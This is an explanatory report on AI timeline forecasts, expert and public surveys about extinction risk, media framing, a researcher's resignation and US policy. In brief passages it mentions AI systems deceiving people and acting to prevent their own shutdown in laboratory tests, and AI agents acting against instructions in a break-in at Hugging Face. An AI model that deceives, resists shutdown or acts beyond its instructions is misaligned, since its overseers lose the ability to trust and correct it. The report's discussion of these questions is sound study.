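Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply changed their forecasts in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From these figures, they calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would be five months ahead of the scenario. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50 percent chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. The term means an AI system so good that a company would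 rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. By November, all the authors thought such a system was likely to arrive during 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

The claim to be ahead of schedule covers only one measure, how much AI speeds up AI research, whereas the earlier grades covered many. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate. The authors' most aggressive model in August had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up of 1.7 by November. The authors concluded that the model was badly wrong, and they may be right, but such a surprising result is also a reason to check the estimate behind it.

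Other people revised their dates after the same METR report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months. Mowshowitz also lists many sceptics. Because the new forecasts are partly based on one estimate, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each forecaster had reached the date independently.

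### Company leaders who were too early

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website, follows 11 prominent predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It lists these four as missed:

- Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
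- Amodei's that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025
- Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

The website's success rate of one in five seems much worse than Todd's verdict that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. They differ partly because the website features the most publicized predictions, and partly because a forecast that comes true a year late is a miss on the website but a near miss for Todd. Anthropic now says that Claude writes over 90 percent of its new code, so Amodei's prediction came true late at his own company, though not necessarily elsewhere. Hinton's forecast has done far worse, since hospitals still employ radiologists five years after the date he gave.

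Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in April 2025 that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. If those predictions were off by the same proportion as the short-term ones Todd describes, AGI would take five to 15 years and arrive between 2030 and 2040. Nobody knows whether the proportion holds over so long a period. A company can largely control when it releases a product planned for six months away, but AGI may depend on discoveries that it can't schedule.

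### The panel that expects AGI around 2050

The forecasting panel that Todd joined gives much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge predictions, runs the panel and regularly questions experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) wrote in the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell "far short" of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

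Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, reports answers from April and May. The institute defined AGI as an AI system that people can buy and that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional who is better than 90 percent of colleagues, judged by the standards of 2025, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks.
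- Running it costs no more than five times as much as paying people for the same work.

The institute then asked how likely it was that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. The median answer was 80 percent. If it did happen, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts gave a 25 percent chance that it would come by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065.

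Reports that quote only "2050" leave out the condition that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80 percent chance that it does gives a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 and a 20 percent chance by 2039. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. The panel therefore expects AGI later than the 2050 figure suggests, but sees a substantial chance that it will arrive within 13 years.

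The milestone is demanding because it covers every non-physical occupation. An AI system that made great discoveries in mathematics but gave poor tax advice would not qualify. A panel member could therefore expect AI to transform research soon and still give a late date for AGI. But this explains only part of the gap between the panel and the *AI 2027* forecasters, who in November gave chances of 35 to 65 percent that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

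### From recent errors to distant dates

AI progress was outpacing the panel's forecast while the survey was still open. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest software task that AI could do with 80 percent success took a person 1.5 hours. The panel expected that figure to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR measured 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos.

The median expert also gave 2030 as the year by which AI would have an even chance of managing eight-hour tasks at the same success rate. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. Even at METR's slowest rate, 196 days per doubling, that would take about nine months, until early 2027. The experts must have expected a marked slowdown, but METR's later estimate for Anthropic suggests the opposite.

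An error in the rate of progress matters more over a long period. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 expected AGI in 2050 but assumed half the true rate of progress towards it. Correcting the rate would halve the 24-year wait and move the date to 2038. That is a good reason to put AGI somewhat earlier than the panel did, especially since its members answered before most of the year's mathematical results.

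But the panel could be wrong about benchmarks and still be right about AGI. Its AGI milestone depends on the last occupation AI masters, whereas FrontierMath covers one of models' strongest subjects. The same forecasters were much more accurate about output and employment, which are closer to what the milestone requires. Progress could also slow if companies run short of money, chips or training data.

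Epoch AI used the AI Digest survey to compare respondents who expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030 with respondents who expected this later. The two groups' forecasts for 2025 were about equally accurate. The group expecting later dates did slightly better, but the difference could have been chance. So far, forecasters' accuracy over one year has been little help in judging which long-range view is right.

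The *AI 2027* forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. In August, co-author Lifland was glad he had allowed for unknown obstacles by choosing a later date than an earlier model had suggested. Three months later, he expected a more difficult milestone in 2027. Forecasters should change their minds when evidence arrives, but such large revisions in so little time show that even specialists' dates could easily be wrong by several years.

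### Surveys about catastrophe

Forecasts about catastrophe are harder to judge because none of the events has happened. To find out why experts disagree about them, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a large AI conference, and analysed answers from 111 (*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 2025). About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers. They rated their knowledge of several technical terms and their agreement with nine statements, none of which involved giving a probability.

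About 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate such risks. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements, which are compatible because a risk can deserve concern even if people overstate it.

Field found two clusters of belief. People in one see AI as a controllable tool, and tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can always switch them off. People in the other see advanced AI as an agent that they may be unable to control, and tend to expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself. The two groups may disagree mainly about what future systems will be like, rather than about present chatbots.

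Experts who worried less also tended to know less about safety research. About 63 percent of all respondents knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that different goals lead to the same intermediate aims. Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments.

The evidence that ignorance causes scepticism is weak. The correlation between knowing the term and rejecting the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks was only 0.23, so one accounts for about 5 percent of the variance in the other. The cause could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Field also gave each participant one of four short texts, three of them warnings, and found that opinions hardly changed. Reading would probably have changed them more if ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, though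 each participant read only one short extract.

Researchers did give probabilities in older surveys. Katja Grace has led four large surveys of AI researchers since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In the 2023 survey, the median respondent gave at least a 5 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly severe. DailyAI reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance at 10 percent or more. Serious concern was therefore common among researchers before the AI agents of 2026 existed, but these figures are too old to show what researchers think now.

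Forecasters give much higher probabilities for smaller disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 percent chance, and the median superforecaster a 70 percent chance, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. People could recover from a disaster of that size and learn from it, so these figures are a poor guide to the chance of extinction.

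### What "more than 10 percent" can mean

Geoffrey Hinton and Evan Hubinger have given the best-known individual figures. On BBC radio in December 2024, Hinton put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within 30 years at 10 to 20 percent. Hubinger put it at more than 10 percent within the next decade, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

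To compare them, one can convert each figure into a constant yearly risk. If p is the total probability and n the number of years, then:

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

If the risk is the same every year, Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent over ten years works out to about 1.05 percent a year (1 − 0.9^0.1). Hinton's range works out to about 0.35 to 0.74 percent a year, so Hubinger's estimate is more alarming even though its total is no higher.

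The yearly figure of 1 percent assumes for convenience that the risk is constant, so it isn't an estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone in 2027. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that Hubinger considers the current risk low. If the risk were 0.1 percent a year for five years, it would have to average about 2 percent a year for the next five to reach the same 10 percent total.

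The science writer Philip Ball complains that Hubinger's number seems "plucked out of thin air, which is not how probabilities work" (Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*). Some probabilities come from counting past cases, as when an insurer works out the chance of a house fire from records of many houses, but there are no such records for civilisations that built superintelligence.

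Probability can also express how strongly someone believes something. Someone who gives extinction a 10 percent chance considers it about as likely as drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten. Weather forecasters and superforecasters can test such beliefs by checking whether events they give a 10 percent chance happen about one time in ten. Passing that test on elections and benchmark scores does not prove that a forecaster has good judgement about extinction.

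A probability is more useful if its author explains how they reached it. Suppose someone sees a 50 percent chance that AI able to overpower humanity will exist within ten years, a 40 percent chance that such an AI would have goals that conflict with human survival, and a 50 percent chance that it would then kill everyone. Multiplying these gives 10 percent. Others can then dispute each estimate, and an alignment breakthrough that halved the second would also halve the total. Ball is right to ask for this kind of explanation, because a bare "more than 10 percent" doesn't show which evidence would change it.

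Waiting will not settle which forecasts are right either. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of human extinction within ten years at 10 percent, another puts it at 0.1 percent, and a reader finds them equally credible. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. If it survives, the reader should favour the lower estimate by only about 53 to 47, because both forecasters thought survival much more likely than extinction.

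### Who answers, and who works at AI companies

The results of an expert survey can depend on which experts choose to answer. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, emailed 8,000 AI researchers and offered each a $50 gift card, but only 120 (1.5 percent) agreed to take part, compared with about 10 percent in Field's survey.

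Even a moderate difference in willingness to reply can distort the result. If 30 percent of researchers were very worried and were twice as likely to reply as the others, 46 percent of the replies would come from them. Worried researchers could also be underrepresented if they were too busy or too discouraged to answer. Field acknowledges that people interested in safety may have been more likely to respond. Most of the safety researchers, who numbered about ten at most, came from the same fellowship programme that supported the study.

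Claims about what experts think can also depend on how organisers recruited the experts. The AI Digest found its forecasters mostly through its newsletter and posts on X, and three quarters of them gave more than a 10 percent chance that machines able to do every job would lead to extremely bad outcomes. The share was much lower in Grace's survey, which recruited researchers who had published at AI conferences.

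People's beliefs also affect whether they work at AI companies. Someone who thinks powerful AI is decades away has less reason to join a company trying to build it, and someone who thinks the work is intolerably dangerous may refuse to join or, like Coxon, leave. Staff who remain may play down dangers they are helping to create, or exaggerate the power of their company's products because they own shares in it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that experts rated AI risks as less likely than American voters did, but could not tell whether the experts were complacent or the voters alarmist.

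Ball argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable judges of AI. He points out that when CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, Coxon referred to the break-in at Hugging Face, which anyone could read about. Ball also thinks that skill in building AI does not make someone an expert in other fields. His example is Hassabis, whose forecast that AI might eliminate all disease in about a decade dismays people who develop drugs.

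Ball's criticism is fair when applied to deferring to insiders on everything, but it goes too far. In Todd's comparison, company leaders predicted the speed of AI progress more accurately than superforecasters, who have no products to sell. Insiders can also learn of problems long before the public does. For example, some OpenAI staff saw early signs of the agents' behaviour about two months before the company disclosed the break-in.

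The risk of extinction depends on the speed of AI progress, but also on how governments react, how well companies defend their computers, and whether an AI system could run power stations and factories without people. Hubinger knows more than most people about whether Anthropic can align its models, but he has no similar advantage on these other matters. His judgment about alignment therefore deserves more weight than his overall estimate of 10 percent.

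## What studies of the public and the media show

Most people who hear a warning about superintelligence will never read a growth model or an incident report. Researchers and pollsters have studied how these people respond and whether their beliefs about AI are accurate. Some of this research began with critics who think that, even if the warnings are partly right, talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing.

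### The distraction argument

*Nature*'s editors made this objection in a 2023 editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." The House of Lords took a similar but milder view, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. It considered fears for human existence exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers from problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation, though one of its committees would not rule out a catastrophe. Branko Marcetic revived the argument two weeks after Coxon's posts, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026). He thinks the debate about superintelligence is largely irrelevant because people already rely on error-prone AI in war, health care and education.

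As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, the argument begins with four claims about what talk of extinction does:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to propose laws about future AI.

The argument then needs one more premise, that these effects distract people from present harms.

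Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each effect exists and whether talk of extinction caused it. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. They found little evidence that companies talk mainly about the future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, for example, its chief executive called the results "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills about deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models.

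They also reject the assumption that attention to one risk must take attention away from another, but they accept that there are some trade-offs. Removing biased text from training data, for instance, may do nothing to prevent extinction.

These examples show that politicians and companies have not stopped dealing with present harms. They are weaker evidence against the claim that talk of extinction has somewhat reduced these efforts, because nobody knows how many laws on present harms politicians would have passed without such talk.

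### Testing the argument on readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract individual readers from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep them consistent.

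The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If the distraction argument were right, the same headlines should have made people less concerned about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. They had these effects:

| Rating of immediate harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
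| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the February result was clearly significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it goes against the distraction argument. The fall of 0.42 in May supports the argument and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, but it did not recur in June, when the sample was larger.

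Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whether or not they had seen the headlines. Larger surveys have had similar results. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about AI in late 2025. Their most common fears were job loss (64 percent) and becoming mentally dependent on AI (56 percent).

The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make people forget about bias or unemployment. They can't show how people respond to reading such headlines every week for years, or how institutions respond. A person can worry more about two things at once, but parliaments, regulators and research funders have limited time, staff and money. To test the argument in institutions, researchers would have to compare budgets, staffing and legislation before and after extinction became a prominent topic, and separate the effect of that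 prominence from the effect of AI's rapid growth. Swoboda and colleagues' examples from California do not replace such a comparison.

### An evening at Harvard

A public lecture gives people much more of the argument than a headline does. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on the book. He then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how opinions changed.

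Before and after the event, audience members estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. They were asked to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded. Of the about 180 people who attended, 89 answered both times, and their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

| Earlier familiarity with the topic | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
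|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The apparent 20-point rise in the median, from the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band, is mostly a result of the wide bands, since 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. The fall among experts came from only two people.

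This was an unusual audience. People who choose to hear a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are likely to take its subject seriously, and these people started with a median estimate of about 50 percent, compared with 5 percent in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The study had no control group, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted. Some people may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the poll was anonymous. Soares and Kestin were studying their own event, but they acknowledge these limits.

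The result suggests that the argument can persuade interested newcomers in person. By contrast, Field's short texts hardly changed the opinions of AI researchers, who may already have had firm views. The Harvard newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, the largest increase of any group. Specialists disagree about this question, so an hour is little time to become much surer of an answer, and a skilled speaker with a bad argument might have had the same effect.

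### How people frame AI

How people interpret a warning also depends on what they think AI is. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) used a computer to sort millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024 into topics. They discussed the topics with 57 people who work with AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, after ChatGPT made AI a popular subject. They found that people use frames, or ready-made ways of interpreting something, to keep up with fast-moving news, talk to people outside their field, decide who is responsible for harm and weigh conflicting goals.

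Most of the frames belong to three debates. The debate about method is over whether people design AI from the top down or its abilities emerge from training on a huge scale. The debate about mind is over whether an AI system is a passive tool or something more like a person. The debate about morality is mainly over whether to slow AI development or speed it up.

Yudkowsky and Soares take a side in all three. They describe AI as something its makers grow without understanding it, as an agent with goals of its own, and as a technology that governments must stop. A listener who thinks of AI as a tool may therefore reject their conclusion before considering the argument for it. Field found that AI researchers are also divided between seeing AI as a tool and seeing it as an agent. Anthis and colleagues add that frames make it hard to promote nuanced positions, because people fall back on the frame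 they already have.

Fluent language makes it easy to think of AI as a mind. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, suggest calling this "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. Coherent and emotional text usually comes from a person, so readers sense a person behind it even when they know a machine produced it. Writers' choice of subject may strengthen the effect. According to *WHO and artificial intelligence*, academic and public debate mostly concerns "strong" narratives, which range from machines with human-like faculties to superintelligence, rather than "weak" ones about particular applications.

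Anthis and colleagues aimed to develop a theory rather than test one. They interviewed professionals and studied texts from no later than 2024. Their study is a useful guide to the kinds of frame in circulation, but it does not measure how many members of the public now hold each one, or whether a change of frame would change anyone's mind about a ban.

### Why experts disagree

Two people can also share a frame but reach opposite conclusions. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for where such people's reasoning diverges. They took 1,943 conclusions from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, where many AI researchers have appeared. They used several language models to break the argument for each conclusion into premises and sort the premises into five types: present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values.

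Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers compared optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from other speakers, and in 82 percent of the 9,182 pairs the two were incompatible. The figure was 37 percent for AI's effects on employment and 26 percent for its effects on human relationships, where optimists and pessimists were often talking about different things.

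The disagreement between the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy is typical. LeCun, an optimist, expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation by other AI systems, much as a filter blocks spam, and argues that new technologies have always led to countermeasures. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Such control, he says, would require the most complex software ever written to run without error for a century or more, with no second chance after a failure. Both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from mistakes.

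Koçak and colleagues found this pattern generally. Disputes about extinction and jobs came mainly from different forecasts and beliefs about causes, while values and definitions mattered more in disputes about relationships. The two sides rarely disagreed about present facts. If that is right, a better description of today's AI will not settle the argument about superintelligence, at least among experts. Evidence about how fast AI improves, or whether developers can correct a model that has gone wrong, would be more useful.

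The large number of pairs makes the percentages look more reliable than they are. All 9,182 pairs come from 193 conclusions, so one talkative guest can affect hundreds of them. For 76 percent of all conclusions, speakers also left at least one premise unstated, and the language models had to supply it. Two people checked the reasoning for a sample of 30 speakers. The main limitation is that the speakers were guests on one technology podcast, and most of them know the field well. Members of the public might disagree about present facts much more often.

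### What the public believes about AI

Many polls ask people whether they fear AI, but few ask what it can do now. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) covered both topics, asking Anthropic's staff and US adults mostly the same questions. A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults were surveyed in August 2026. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do but very different expectations.

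| Answer | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

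Among both the public and Anthropic's employees, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups therefore seem to reason about the economy in much the same way, but from different expectations of AI. When the researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, the median growth in US output for 2030 was 17.1 percent for the employees and 5.4 percent for the public, though even 5.4 percent would be extraordinary for the United States.

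This study is the best evidence that the public does not greatly misjudge present AI, but the public's views agree with those of Anthropic's staff, who could be wrong. The employees know the models well but may overrate them, and many do the kind of work that AI does best. It is too early to know whose expectations for 2030 are more accurate. Since the survey, AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem and proved the Riemann hypothesis, and both results make the staff's answer about discoveries look more reasonable than it did in August.

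A person can be unimpressed by today's AI and still fear what comes next. VandeHei and Allen (2026) call AI "simultaneously underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory" in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*.

### A poll with a quiz

The Future of Life Institute commissioned a poll of 2,000 US adults, which the polling firm Bryson Gillette conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The institute published the results when it launched its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The poll, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), included 16 questions testing knowledge of what AI can already do. About 24 percent of respondents got at least 12 right, 61 percent got between eight and 11, and 15 percent got fewer.

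People with high scores were more worried. Among them, 79 percent considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of those with low scores. The pollsters concluded that people who know more about AI are more likely to recognise its risks.

But some of the quiz questions have disputed answers. To score full marks, a person had to say that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. Models have done both in laboratory tests, but researchers disagree about what those tests mean. Someone who had read only the warnings could therefore outscore someone who had read the sceptics carefully, so the quiz partly measures agreement with the sponsor. Other measures of knowledge gave different results. About 52 percent of people who worked in AI supported unrestricted development, as did 46 percent of those who rated their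 own knowledge as advanced or expert.

### What the wording does

Before giving their opinions, people in the same poll read a description of superhuman AI that defined the term much as Bostrom defines superintelligence. They also read that many researchers think such AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The description mentioned both benefits and risks, and people then rated a list of each.

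Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) emphasises that 64 percent opposed developing superhuman AI at least until it is proven safe and controllable. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* divides the figure into 30 percent who wanted nobody ever to develop it and 34 percent who would accept it once it was confirmed that people can control it. The article discloses that the institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher. The 64 percent figure fairly summarises the answers to this question.

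In the press release for the statement, the Future of Life Institute quotes its president, Max Tegmark, as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Tegmark counted everyone as an opponent of a race except the 5 percent who wanted companies to develop such AI as quickly as possible. His 95 percent therefore includes people who were unsure and roughly 11 percent who were content for companies to develop it through normal business.

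About 49 percent also expected superhuman AI within five years, by 2030. In Anthropic's later survey, only 39 percent expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by then. That share should have been larger, because such a discovery is a much easier milestone and a machine that fit the description in the first poll would easily reach it. The polls surveyed different people, but the description's claim about progress within weeks may also have made superhuman AI seem closer. Either way, many people probably do not have a settled view about such dates.

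Support for a ban on more powerful AI also depends on the alternative offered. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, asked 1,007 likely US voters to choose between pairs of policies. According to its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 63 percent preferred a temporary ban to no regulation, but only 21 percent preferred the ban to mandatory safety standards. A headline could therefore describe the same people as supporting or opposing a ban. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported a similar preference for slowing AI development but not stopping it.

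The institute also found that 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Respondents could only agree or disagree, with no drawback or rival policy to weigh, and such questions tend to attract agreement. The questions that offered a choice between policies are a better guide to what voters would accept.

### Whether fear has grown

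Polls taken after Coxon's resignation found widespread fear. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) appeared on the same day and may describe the same poll. The second reports that about two thirds see at least a moderate risk. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent were concerned about a threat to human survival, though Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

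Some polls found similar numbers years ago, so these numbers do not prove that fear has grown. In 2023, 61 percent of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future, and in a YouGov poll that Kestin and Soares cite, 70 percent of voters agreed with the Statement on AI Risk. Another YouGov poll, in March 2025, found only 37 percent concerned that AI could end the human race. Differences in wording could explain much of the variation.

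Comparing one pollster's results over time is safer. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, going from 45 to 44 percent. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Support for safeguards is much less partisan. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 88 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

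### Why Coxon's posts spread

The posts in which Coxon resigned from Anthropic reached a far larger audience than similar warnings had. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares three resignations:

| Person and company | Date | Views on X |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
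| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 100 million within days |

The periods differ. One person can also view a post several times, so Lichtenberg is wrong to refer at one point to over 100 million accounts. But neither problem could explain a gap this large.

Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, but the comparison is doubtful. In the sentence Lichtenberg quotes, Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" at one company. Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril", which is dramatic but vague. Coxon was more specific, naming two companies, a cause of death and a decade. Blunt claims are easier to repeat, so some of the difference may come from the posts themselves.

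Coxon also had support from people who still worked at Anthropic. Hubinger and Marks publicly backed the warning, and their colleague Joe Benton called it "broadly accurate". Their support made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee, and every reply gave journalists something new to report. But it cannot fully explain the attention, because people had to notice the first posts before they could reply. More than 1,100 AI workers had also signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July without attracting comparable attention.

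Anger at data centres is another possible cause. Lichtenberg cites polls in which 64 percent of Americans thought building them rapidly was not good, 77 percent worried about electricity prices, and at least 71 percent opposed having one nearby. Opinion had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma resigned, so Coxon addressed a public already hostile to the industry.

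The timing fits, but people can oppose a data centre because of its electricity use without fearing extinction. The AI Policy Institute's poll offers some evidence of a connection. In June, 57 percent preferred a ban on local data centres to allowing them with no rules for AI, but only 38 percent preferred a ban when the alternative included safety and security rules for the AI inside them. Some of the opposition therefore seems to be about AI itself, though the rules also included help for workers, which may have persuaded some people.

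The break-in at Hugging Face had given the public a recent example of AI agents acting against instructions, which neither Leike nor Sharma could point to. OpenAI also announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem the day Coxon resigned, so AI was already in the news. Both events probably made the warning more believable. But Lichtenberg cites no survey of the people who shared the posts, and three resignations are too few to show how much each cause contributed.

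Attention can also attract more attention. Lichtenberg describes what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so more of them repeat it. In a related process called an information cascade, people copy others because so many seem to have judged the matter already. A small early accident, such as which popular account shares a post first, can then greatly change how many people see it. This would help explain why Sharma's warning drew fewer views than Leike's had almost two years earlier, even though AI had become much more capable in between.

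A simple model shows why such a crowd can be wrong. Suppose a claim is false and each person's own judgement is right 60 percent of the time. People decide in turn whether to endorse the claim, and each can see the earlier decisions. If the first two both endorse it, the third should endorse it too, even against their own judgement, because two opinions outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position. If the first two disagree, their decisions cancel out and the next two start again.

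The chance that both people in a pair are wrong is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent, and the chance that both are right is 36 percent. The crowd therefore endorses the false claim with a probability of 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or about 31 percent. In a cascade, endorsements after the first two add no information. If thousands of people instead judged the claim independently and then voted, a wrong majority would be almost impossible.

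Cascades spread true claims as readily as false ones, so the spread of Coxon's warning is no reason to think it was wrong. Its 100 million views also do not make it more likely to be true than Sharma's warning, which reached about a hundredth of that audience.

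## How the language of superintelligence entered government policy

Coxon's warning of 8 September 2026 reached Congress within days. Three weeks later the US government adopted the campaigners' term, making "Super Intelligence" its official name for AI, but it did not accept their warning. President Trump had recently called fears that AI would destroy humanity a hoax. Warnings influenced some of the year's policies, but officials also responded to what AI systems had done, to the companies' wishes and to the coming elections.

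### From Biden's order to Trump's

Governments first acted on warnings of this kind in 2023. Five months after the extinction statement, President Biden ordered companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Days later, at a summit in Britain, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". President Trump cancelled the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

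Trump returned to the subject because models had become good at hacking. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* describes his order of 2 June 2026 as an attempt to strengthen the country's defences after models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos exposed alarming security flaws.

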